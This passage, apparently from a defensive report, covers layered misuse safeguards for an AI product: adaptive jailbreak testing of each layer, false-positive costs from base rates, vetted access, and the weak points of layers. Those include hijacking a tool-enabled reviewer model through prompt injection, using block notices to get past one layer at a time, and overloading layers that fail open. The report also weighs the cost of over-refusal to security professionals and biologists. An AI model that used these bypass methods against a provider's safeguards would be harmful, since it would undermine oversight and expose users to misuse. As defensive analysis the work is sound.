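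The developers' own numbers are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's refusals, which are one layer of OpenAI's stack. OpenAI also retests Astra against bypasses from earlier testing periods and runs new automated attacks. Retesting shows whether old problems have stayed fixed, but only new attacks can find problems that nobody has reported.

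Public rankings published late in 2026 have a similar limit. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and some of the requests use common attack techniques. An attacker who reacts to each refusal may do much better. Gray Swan, an AI security company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations.

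### A procedure for testing a stack

A provider with a version of its model that lacks refusal training can test its stack in the following way.

1. Choose prohibited aims that differ in substance as well as wording, and group them by field.
2. Attack the model with no safeguards, then with each layer alone, then with the assembled stack. Give the attackers the same time or number of tries in each case, and let them see every refusal.
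3. Repeat each attack at least three times from a fresh start.
4. Send the requests that succeeded in one case through all the others. This shows which layers fail on the same requests, and whether the attack on the unprotected model was too weak to be a fair baseline.
5. Do all of this again with a different kind of attacker, such as human testers after an automated attack.
6. Send ordinary traffic and harmless look-alikes through the assembled stack and count what it refuses.

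The fourth step matters because attacking a layer can produce more effective requests than attacking the bare model. In the Saudi study, the large attack achieved 15% of the aims against unprotected Llama 2, but the requests it had developed against the vote succeeded 42% of the time on the same unprotected model.

Account-level enforcement needs a separate run, because the provider would otherwise ban the testers before they had learned much about the other layers. A run with enforcement off shows what those layers can do against someone with unlimited tries. The provider can then switch enforcement on and count how many tries an account gets before the provider acts against it.

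Suppose the provider of the invented product tests 200 prohibited aims this way and gets these results.

| Safeguards in place | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 191 | 190 | 190 |
| Refusal training only | 124 | 117 | 131 | 124 |
| Input filter only | 96 | 88 | 101 | 95 |
| Output classifier only | 41 | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| All three | 33 | 29 | 40 | 34 |

Each layer missed 10% of a fixed test set, so the provider might have expected 20 successful attacks against the output classifier alone and almost none against the full stack. Adaptive attackers succeeded 41 times against the classifier and 34 times against the stack. That difference of 7 is smaller than the difference of 10 or 11 between repeated runs against the same safeguards, so three runs are not enough to show that refusal training and the input filter add anything to the output classifier against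 this attacker. The provider should try another kind of attack before removing either of them, because a layer that appears useless against one attacker may be the most effective against another.

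## Setting thresholds and paying for false positives

A provider that keeps a layer because it may help against some future attacker also keeps that layer's false positives. In the hypothetical product, each layer stops 900 prohibited conversations a day and wrongly blocks about 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

### Why rare misuse makes most blocks wrong

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for software that monitors computers for break-ins. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

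He then imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flags all 20 of those records but also wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true. For two thirds of the alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

The same calculation works for an AI layer:

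share of blocks that are right = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, or the share of conversations in which users seek prohibited help (0.0001 in the invented product), m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate.

| Layer | Prohibited requests stopped per day | Legitimate conversations blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
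| Misses nothing, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.0% |
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 0.009% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

A perfect catch rate would barely change the share, while cutting false positives tenfold would raise it more than eightfold. The third row is realistic because Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of traffic in total.

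Axelsson worried mainly that the person reading the alarms would lose trust in them. When he wrote, nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. They suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on an operator's trust, so a layer whose blocks are 98% wrong may still be worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden on the people it wrongly stops.

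Adding layers blocks more legitimate conversations unless the layers all make the same errors. The three layers of the invented product would together block 50,000 legitimate conversations a day if they all blocked the same ones, and 150,000 if they never blocked the same one. If their errors were independent, they would block about 149,000, because two rare errors seldom fall on the same conversation. The total may even exceed 150,000, since the assembled stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused some harmless requests that no single layer had refused.

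Overlap between layers is therefore harmful when they miss the same misuse, but helpful when they block the same legitimate users. A designer who adds a layer that uses different evidence to catch what the others miss should expect it to also block legitimate users whom the others would allow.

### What false alarms do to security analysts

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that monitors an organization's systems and decides which alarms need action. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analyzed four years of network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center. Its nine members faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software began handling some of them automatically in 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. Yet when the researchers compared 11 successful attacks with the alerts, they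 found that 4 could not be detected from the alerts.

Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, takes the term from SOC staff. One analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them. Most of these turned out to be benign triggers. One SOC had a customer that sells a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the same words are a command to delete data.

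Too many false alarms can make staff distrust the tool. In 2013, a newly installed detection system at the US retailer Target detected the malware that criminals were using to steal customers' card data, but the security team did not act on the alarm. The team had also turned off the system's automatic deletion of malicious files. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centers avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business because they have seen so many false alarms.

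The experimental evidence on attention is weaker than these accounts suggest. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 51 volunteers at a US university to judge simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% were false for the other. The median participant in the 86% group took about 40% longer, and a third of the alarms they escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

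Most of the difference in the share of escalated alarms that were real would have appeared even if both groups had judged equally well. If everyone had escalated 83% of the real alarms and 21% of the false ones, that share would have been 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, because the second group saw fewer real alarms. Both groups got about three quarters of their decisions right and did not differ significantly in how many real alarms they caught. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but not that they impair judgment. It also lasted less than an hour, too short to show what months of false alarms do. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study of phishing emails in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. The invented product's flags are 98% false, closer to that study than to Layman and Roden's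 experiment.

### Remedies that researchers measured

One remedy is to rank the alerts so that analysts read the most suspicious first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) scored each alert on five features, including its severity and how many different detection rules fired on the same machine within an hour. It tested the scores on eight sets of alerts. In the set with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 were true and 9,142 were false. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true ones, whereas ranking by severity alone would have put 28.6 there on average.

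Analysts who read only that top tenth would do a tenth of the work and miss one true alert. They would still read about 20 false alerts for each true one, so ranking reduces the workload much more than it reduces the share of alerts that are false. Uetz and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and only one of their data sets includes ordinary activity from a real company. They note that attackers who know the scoring could spread their steps over time to lower their scores.

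A fixed procedure for each alert can also help. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with a commercial SOC to write one in which analysts check whether the alert is relevant, whether related alerts exist, what else the affected machine was doing and whether there is evidence that the attack succeeded. Ten of the SOC's analysts then classified real and simulated alerts, and those who followed the procedure were 2.5 times as likely to be accurate. The test may have favored them, because a senior analyst from the same SOC supplied the correct answers and a senior analyst had also helped to write the procedure.

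Experienced staff can often reach the right answer without being able to explain why it is right. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 SOC employees judged real alarms correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

### What carries over to account reviewers

People who review flagged accounts at an AI provider do much the same work as SOC analysts. If the invented product sent every conversation that one layer flags to a person, and each took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 530 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the highest-ranked tenth would take 53. The features that worked best for Uetz and colleagues were many alerts and many kinds of alert close together. The equivalent for an AI provider is several different layers flagging one account within a short period. But the ranking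 might not work as well on accounts, because a person with professional reasons for their requests may trigger every layer at once.

A fixed procedure probably helps in AI misuse review too, and it matters more for bans than for network alerts because a banned user may appeal and the reviewer then has to give a reason. Reviewers probably also face pressure to be overcautious. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they report almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. A reviewer who could be blamed for leaving one dangerous account open has the same incentive to ban.

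Reviewers at an AI provider have less context than analysts in a security operations center (SOC) and get less feedback on their mistakes. An SOC analyst can ask the customer whether a server's unusual behavior was expected, and some SOCs review past alarms with customers to tune the rules. A reviewer of conversations usually can't check the user's explanation, and the provider learns of a wrong block only if the user complains. An easy way for users to report wrong blocks would give the provider some of the feedback that SOCs get from customers.

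The larger difference is that most AI blocks never reach a reviewer. If a classifier wrongly blocks 50,000 conversations, the mistakes affect 50,000 users but don't tire out any employees. SOCs are reluctant to automate responses because a wrong action can take down a business system. An AI provider has better reasons to automate, since a wrong block usually deprives one user of one answer, and reviewing a dangerous answer after it has been sent can't undo it. But automation also makes wrong blocks harder to notice for the team that sets the threshold, because it has no queue of alarms to work through.

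### Who gets blocked by mistake

False positives don't affect all users equally. If all 50,000 wrong blocks in the invented product fell on security and biology professionals, who account for 1% of conversations, half of their conversations would be blocked, while the average false positive rate would still be 0.5%.

Security professionals are the best-documented case of users affected by false positives. Astra usually completes the exploit tasks under Daybreak Blue but almost never with standard access, and an authorized tester may have to do such work every week. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, lists code review, patching and threat modeling among the uses of the previous generation's standard model, and reserves exploit development and penetration testing for a specialized one. False positives therefore mostly affect people whose job is to attack systems with permission.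 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) probably overstates the problem when it reports that the filters on OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting, some security researchers say that even Daybreak Blue's looser restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the guardrails removed. These researchers have an interest in looser rules, but their complaint is plausible because the restrictions apply only to people who use the hosted product.

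The evidence on how false positives affect biologists comes mostly from tests. The 4.7% false positive rate that SecureBio measured for Astra is roughly nine times that of the hypothetical layers, but it doesn't show how many working biologists lose answers they need or what they do next. Refusal rates averaged over all traffic don't show this either, because very few users are biologists. A provider could find out by measuring refusals separately for accounts it knows belong to laboratories, hospitals and universities.

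Many of these blocks are benign triggers in the SOC sense. The classifier correctly recognizes a request for exploit code, but the person asking has permission. Reading the text more accurately won't fix this, because an authorized tester and a criminal may send the same words.

### Alternatives to blocking

A provider does not have to block whatever a layer flags.

| Response to a flag | Effect on prohibited requests | Cost to legitimate users |
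|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the answer, but shows the attacker which wording failed | They lose the answer |
| Warn, then answer | Stops only people whom the warning deters | A short interruption |
| Give a limited answer | Withholds the part that could do damage | Small for students, large for professionals who need the details |
| Flag for later review | Lets the answer out, but can stop the next one | None at first, though someone may read the conversation |
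| Open access to vetted users | Leaves other users' blocks in place, but adds a risk from approved or stolen accounts | An application and an identity check |

A warning suits common misuse that does little harm per answer, such as writing fake product reviews. Its effect will probably fade, though, because people learn to click past warnings that are usually wrong. A limited answer works when the model can meet the legitimate need without giving the dangerous detail. For the flaw in the bank's server, the model could explain how the flaw arises and how to patch it, without writing the exploit. That would help the bank's engineers but not its penetration testers, who need the exploit itself.

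Flagging for later review makes sense if a single answer does little harm and a harmful project needs many. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before acting. An AI provider could use a simple version of this by acting only when an account is flagged a second time.

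Waiting for a second flag filters out most random false positives, but not people whose ordinary work looks like misuse. Suppose one conversation each from 10 million accounts produces flags on 900 misusers and 50,000 legitimate users, and everyone then starts a second conversation of the same kind. If wrong flags fall on legitimate users at random, the second conversation flags 810 of the misusers and only 250 of the legitimate users, so 76% of the accounts with two flags belong to misusers. If the wrong flags all fall on professionals, half of whose conversations trigger the layer, the second conversation flags 25,000 of them, and only 3% of the accounts with two flags belong to misusers. To tell these professionals from misusers, the provider needs to know who is asking.

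### Vetted access

OpenAI's program is the largest of this kind that it or its competitors have described in detail. It began in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals and expanded in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Approved users faced fewer blocks on work that could serve both attack and defense, and those in the highest tiers could use a model trained to refuse less often. Anthropic was far more restrictive at the time, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

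Since August the OpenAI program has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds a purpose-trained security model and allows offensive testing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI security club*. The rules for admission differ:

- Individuals must be at least 18 and apply for approval, which OpenAI says is not automatic. It considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider security field.
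- Organizations go through a check of the business and then an internal review of eligibility. They have to qualify separately for Red, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains.
- Approved security firms can use the models on behalf of their customers, who get no direct access. Safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

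Exempting security firms that act as intermediaries lets many organizations benefit with fewer exempted accounts, which limits the attack surface. This arrangement is less useful to independent researchers. OpenAI has said that it wants clear, objective criteria and does not want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves, but judging someone's ability to strengthen the security field leaves much room for discretion.

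Mistakes in vetting are also false positives. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user losing access after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI confirmed. According to the post, a new check then found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the result. Others report similar losses in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. These accounts are unverified and don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a vetting program needs a person with the authority to overturn an automated decision.

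OpenAI reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that the EU's cybersecurity agency found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that developers have fixed them all. In a related review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services. The security findings show that vetted users do valuable work, but they don't show how many qualified people OpenAI turned away or how many approved accounts were misused. A provider needs both numbers to judge its admission rules.

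Daybreak covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help a virologist whose questions trigger the biology layers. Vetting is harder in biology. A penetration tester can show the system owner's permission and a defined scope, but no single owner can accept the risk of a dangerous pathogen on everyone's behalf. Credentials are also weaker evidence of good intent, since all five of Anthropic's published biology cases involved working scientists. A biology program would probably have to approve projects as well as people, perhaps through the biosafety committees many research institutions already have. In either field, collecting identity documents adds a security burden because the stored documents are a target for theft.

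### When a catch is worth its false positives

Let h be the average harm from one leaked answer, minus the harm the user could have done with another supplier's answer, and c the average harm from one wrong block. Blocking a request is worthwhile if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability that the request is prohibited. In the invented product, 1.8% of a layer's blocks are correct, so the layer is worthwhile overall if a leaked answer does more than 56 times as much harm as a wrong block.

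A decision to add a layer depends only on the additional blocks. The same is true of a decision to lower a classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks. Leaving aside running costs, either change is worthwhile if

h / c > additional legitimate conversations blocked / additional prohibited requests stopped.

The table applies this rule to an invented output classifier at three thresholds, then adds more layers to the classifier at the middle threshold. It assumes each wrong block costs the user $2 in lost time.

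| Change | Additional prohibited requests stopped | Additional legitimate conversations blocked | Wrong blocks per additional catch | Harm per answer needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a high threshold | 700 | 5,000 | 7 | $14 |
| Lower it to the middle threshold | 200 | 45,000 | 225 | $450 |
| Lower it again | 50 | 150,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| Middle threshold plus a second, independent layer | 90 | 49,700 | 550 | $1,100 |
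| The same with an overlap of 0.43 | 51 | 49,700 | 975 | $1,950 |
| Middle threshold plus a third, independent layer | 9 | 49,500 | 5,500 | $11,000 |

At the middle threshold, the classifier wrongly blocks an average of 56 conversations for each prohibited request it stops, but each additional request caught by lowering the threshold from high to middle comes with 225 wrong blocks. The table also shows that adding a second layer stops additional misuse with fewer wrong blocks per catch than lowering the threshold again, even when the layers overlap substantially.

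The more harm a leaked answer does, the further down the list a provider should go. If the harm is $10, none of these blocks is justified and a warning is the better response. At $3,000, which might be the average for help with fraud, the middle threshold and a second layer are worthwhile, but the lowest threshold and a third layer are not. At $50,000, perhaps for a working exploit, all the changes are worthwhile. A provider should therefore make a separate table for each field, with its own traffic and error rates, instead of choosing one threshold for the whole product.

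The cost of a wrong block also varies. If the blocked users are mostly security professionals who lose $50 of work each time, the third layer is justified only when the harm per answer is at least $275,000, and the exploit case no longer meets that threshold. If vetted access then exempted nine in ten of the legitimate users the layer would block, the threshold would fall to about $27,500 and the layer would be worthwhile again, provided that misuse by exempted accounts stayed rare.

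The number of additional catches should come from adaptive attacks on the assembled stack. In the invented test where the full stack's advantage over the output classifier alone could have been due to chance, the other two layers might have added no catches. If they added none, defending against that attacker would not justify their false positives, however severe the harm.

For the worst harms, h is mostly guesswork. Suppose an answer about biological weapons had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that cost $100 billion. Its expected harm would be $100,000, which justifies a third independent layer but falls just short of the roughly $109,000 needed for a fourth. At one in 100,000, the fourth would be easily justified. Each additional independent layer in this example needs about ten times as much harm to justify it as the one before, so two people whose estimates of that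 chance differ by a factor of ten will disagree by roughly one layer.

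## Checking whether a new layer creates new weaknesses

A layer that catches enough misuse to justify its false positives can still be a poor choice if attackers can turn it against the provider or its users. Attackers have done this with network defenders' own equipment. In 2025, an intruder used a flaw that had been public for several months to bypass the login on a French organization's firewall, then restricted the real administrators' rights and locked them out. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, handled the case and found 3,700 administration pages exposed to the internet in France (ANSSI, 2026).

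### Security equipment as the way in

Firewalls decide which traffic may enter a network, and VPN gateways let staff connect from outside. Anyone on the internet can send data to them, and security teams group them with routers and similar equipment as edge devices. In 2024, more than half of the cases in which ANSSI mounted its highest level of response began with flaws in security equipment of this kind.

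The share is much smaller among breaches in general. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, 31% of which began with an exploited flaw. VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches were involved in only 5% of all the breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier, according to Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for such devices. Part of the rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. In the previous edition, exploited flaws accounted for 20% of breaches, and 22% of those flaws were in VPN and edge devices (DomainTools, 2025). If each flaw led to about the same number of breaches, that would be roughly 4% of the total.

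The French figure is probably so much higher because it covers the most serious cases, which often involve spies. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available) in 2025, 21 of them in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google could link to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances.

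IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC* reports that Australia's cyber agency recorded more than 120 incidents involving attacks on edge devices in 2024–25, and that 96% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate is probably inflated, since few organizations report an attack that their firewall repelled. These figures don't show that a network would be safer without a firewall, because they leave out the break-ins that firewalls prevented.

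Other products are at risk besides security products. The four flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2024 cases were all in edge devices (CyberScoop, 2025), but the top three in 2025 were in business application servers (AlgeriaTech, 2026). Both kinds of product are reachable from the internet and have wide access to the systems behind them.

### Why attackers choose these devices

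Attackers target edge devices partly for their privileged access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted by SANS, points to the devices' "extensive reach into an organization's network" and their connections to the systems that manage identities. Kutscher describes intruders using a device's own traffic-recording functions to collect passwords passing through it. Malware on these devices often survives restarts and cleanup.

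The devices also have to interpret data from strangers. Charrier and colleagues found that missing input checks and incomplete authorization were common flaws in the security and networking products. Each format a product reads adds code that an attacker can try to break. In 2016, the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy showed that Symantec's antivirus software unpacked suspicious files inside the Windows kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. An attacker could take over a computer by emailing a file to its user, even if nobody opened the file. ANSSI lists anti-spam gateways among the devices that attackers target. These gateways are the closest counterpart to an AI input filter because they read messages from strangers.

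Google counted 14 edge-device zero-days in 2025 but believes the true number is higher because most edge devices can't run monitoring software. In one case ANSSI handled, the intruder patched the flaws after using them, so the owner's scans showed the devices as up to date.

Every device also needs upkeep. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws in Verizon's 2025 data, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed groups break in through devices that manufacturers no longer update. US civilian agencies have 12 to 18 months to replace such devices, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

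Web browsers show that software can constantly process hostile input without becoming the easiest way for attackers to get in. They accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues think hardening has worked, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. Modern browsers process web pages in a sandbox, an isolated process with few rights, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the page-reading code needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

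### What an AI layer reads, can do and reveals

The same properties can be checked for each AI layer.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Text and files from the user, or from strangers whose documents the user submits | Block a request | That the request failed before the model answered |
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | Decline | The model's reasons, in its own words |
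| Output classifier | The answer, which the user can influence | Pause or stop the answer | The point in the answer at which it intervened |
| Account-level enforcement | Flags, stored conversations and identity documents | Limit or ban a user | To an intruder, everything in storage |

Refusal training adds the least attack surface because the model already processes the conversation. Account-level enforcement probably adds the most because it needs stored data and staff who can access that data.

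### A classifier that reads the attacker's text

Many input filters and output classifiers are language models that read text an attacker wrote or influenced, so they are open to prompt injection. The comparison with firewalls is weak here because the consequences are usually much smaller. An attacker who exploits a VPN gateway can run programs on it and move further into the network, whereas fooling a classifier produces a wrong verdict on one conversation, which a test with adaptive attackers already counts in the miss rate.

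The difference disappears if the classifier has access to tools or credentials. Suppose a provider builds an automated reviewer that can look up accounts, read past conversations and lift restrictions. A user who takes control of that reviewer could read other people's conversations or remove the limits on their own account. The provider can prevent this by letting the model return only a few fixed verdicts, such as "pass", "block" and "refer to a person", and having ordinary code act on them.

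A layer can also weaken security by making another layer less strict. Suppose the invented product's input filter marks the requests it passes as "checked", and this causes the model's refusal training to miss 50% of the prohibited ones instead of 10%. If attackers learn to bypass the filter every time, all 1,000 prohibited requests reach the model, which answers 500, and the output classifier lets 50 of those answers out. Without the filter, only 10 would get out. Providers can avoid this by letting layers that read text make other layers stricter but never looser, and by basing exemptions on vetted identity.

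The comparison with security products is strongest for layers that check files. To check an uploaded document or image, a layer has to open it with ordinary software, which can have the same kinds of flaws as an antivirus engine. Astra's break-ins during OpenAI's tests suggest that a provider's own software may well have such flaws. The provider should open files in a sandbox with no network access or stored passwords, and discard the sandbox afterwards.

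### What a block notice gives away

An attacker can learn from a notice identifying the layer that blocked a request which layers the request got past. Suppose each of three layers independently lets 10% of an attacker's wordings through. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs an average of 1,000 attempts to get a prohibited answer. In the best case for the attacker, knowing which layer blocked each attempt makes it possible to find wording that passes one layer at a time, at about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. If the provider closes each account after ten attempts, the notice reduces the number of accounts needed from about 100 to three.

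Real layers are less independent than this, because a change that gets past one may trigger another. The true saving would be smaller, but the calculation still shows why a provider should use the same notice for every layer. Identical wording may not hide which layer acted, since an input filter usually responds faster than an output classifier, and an answer that stops halfway shows that the model agreed to write it. Holding back each answer until the classifier has finished would keep users from seeing partial answers, but every user would wait longer.

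Vague notices also hurt legitimate users. When the bank's security engineer is wrongly blocked, they can't tell whether to rephrase, apply for vetted access or complain. A reference number in the notice solves most of this problem, because support staff can look up which layer blocked the request and why, while the attacker learns nothing from the number itself.

### Triggering a filter in someone else's service

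Some safeguards let an outsider get a legitimate user blocked. Login systems that lock an account after several wrong passwords have had this weakness for decades, because anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out. AI products that read other people's documents can have the same weakness.

Suppose the bank uses the invented product to summarize customers' emails, 50 at a time. A stranger with no access to the bank's or the provider's systems could send one email containing a prohibited request and cause the input filter to reject the whole batch, so the bank would lose 50 summaries. If the provider also closes accounts after ten flagged requests, ten such emails might lead it to close the bank's account.

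Checking each email separately would limit the loss to one summary. The provider can also record which text the account holder typed and which came from an outside document, because the source is available to the program that sends the text to the model. Flags caused by outside text could then go to a person for review instead of counting automatically toward a ban.

A provider can't ignore outside text, because a misuser could put a prohibited request into a document and claim that a stranger wrote it. The layers should still block the answer, but the provider should penalize the account only after a reviewer has checked the case. This slows enforcement against misusers who use the trick, but the delay is probably justified because it protects business customers who handle mail from the public from automatic penalties for what strangers send them.

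### When a layer stops working

A layer may crash or become too slow to respond. The provider then has to choose between letting traffic through unchecked (failing open) and stopping it (failing closed). Security products have the same problem. In July 2024, without any attack, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

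If the invented product's output classifier failed for an hour, it would miss about 417,000 conversations, 42 of them seeking prohibited help. If the layers were independent, the input filter and refusal training would together let through 1% of those 42. Failing open, which lets conversations continue without the classifier, would therefore leak about 0.4 answers, compared with 0.04 if the classifier were working. Failing closed would block all 417,000 conversations. At the $2 per wrong block used earlier, that would cost about $830,000 to prevent fewer than 0.4 leaked answers, or about $2.2 million per answer.

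Failing closed can be worth its cost if it applies only to dangerous subjects. Suppose 1% of conversations concern high-risk biology or cybersecurity, and these include half of the prohibited requests. Stopping these conversations for an hour would affect about 4,200 of them and cost $8,300, or roughly $44,000 for each leaked answer prevented. That is less than the $50,000 in harm assumed for a working exploit in the earlier example. But the provider needs a separate component to identify these conversations while the classifier is down.

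These estimates assume that prohibited requests keep arriving at the usual rate. An attacker who discovers that a layer fails open could overload it on purpose or wait for the next outage. The provider should therefore limit how much work one user can give such a layer, store any unchecked conversations, and run the classifier on them later.

Silent failures are worse than crashes because nobody decides how to respond to them. After a software change, a classifier may keep running but receive no traffic. A status page would still show it as active, much as the French scans showed compromised devices as up to date. Sending a few known prohibited requests through every route each hour would reveal the failure.

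### Stored conversations and identity documents

Account-level enforcement requires data that attackers can steal without fooling a model, so it offers the most direct comparison with conventional security. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder at a company handling its customer support may have obtained government ID photos from about 70,000 users. Many had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age. Outsourcing the checks did not prevent users from losing control of their documents.

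If the invented product keeps every conversation for 30 days, it holds 300 million at a time. Keeping only those that one layer flags would reduce this to about 1.5 million, but reviewers could no longer find projects that someone had split into harmless-looking requests. Kutscher's advice to keep network logs well beyond 90 days is harder to apply to conversations, which may contain medical questions or company secrets. One compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep a record of which account triggered which layer, and when, for longer. That record would show a pattern of flags on an account, but not what the user was trying to do.

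Providers can more easily limit what they keep from identity documents. Once a provider has checked a passport, it usually needs only the result, the date and a way to recognize the same person again, so it can delete the passport image. It may have to keep more if the law requires it or the user appeals.

Attackers may also try to steal the layer itself. Charrier and colleagues report that spies linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that would help them find new flaws. A stolen output classifier would let attackers test requests without the provider seeing them, so providers should protect their classifiers about as carefully as their models.

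After a breach, fixing the flaw may not be enough. In attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, intruders took the keys that protect sensitive data, and ANSSI advises replacing them as well as installing the patch. For an AI provider, such secrets would include reviewers' logins and customers' API keys.

### Reviewing a proposed layer

| Question about the layer | Design choice |
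|---|---|
| Does it open files from outside? | Use a sandbox with no network access or stored passwords |
| Can it do more than return a verdict? | Give it no tools or credentials, and let ordinary code act on a fixed set of verdicts |
| Can it relax another layer? | Let it only make others stricter, and base exemptions on vetted identity |
| Can a user tell which layer acted? | Send the same notice for all layers, with a reference number for appeals |
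| Can a stranger trigger it in a customer's account? | Record where the text came from, block only the affected item, and have a person decide on penalties |
| What happens when it fails? | Fail closed for the most dangerous subjects, fail open elsewhere with later checks, and test every route hourly |
| What data does it store? | Delete identity images after the check, and keep conversations for less time than the record of flags |
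| Who maintains it? | Name an owner, and remove the layer when nobody updates it |

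## Account enforcement and where blocked users go

The layers that screen text do not affect how often someone tries. In the invented product, a person who fails to get exploit code can send a new version of the request a minute later, and the layers screen it without taking the earlier attempt into account. Only account-level enforcement can limit the number of attempts. It is also the measure most likely to send people to another supplier, so how much harm it prevents depends on what they can get there.

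### Limiting the number of tries

With three independent layers, each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a prohibited answer, so the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one prohibited answer | Accounts needed if the provider bans after ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 300 |

Halving the miss rate of the layered safeguards would double the number of tries an attacker needs for the same chance of getting an answer, which matters little to someone who can automate the tries. If each account is banned after ten tries, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for a 63% chance, so the answer costs roughly 100 times the price of an account. That is $25 if an account costs $0.25, but $50,000 if each one takes a stolen identity worth $500.

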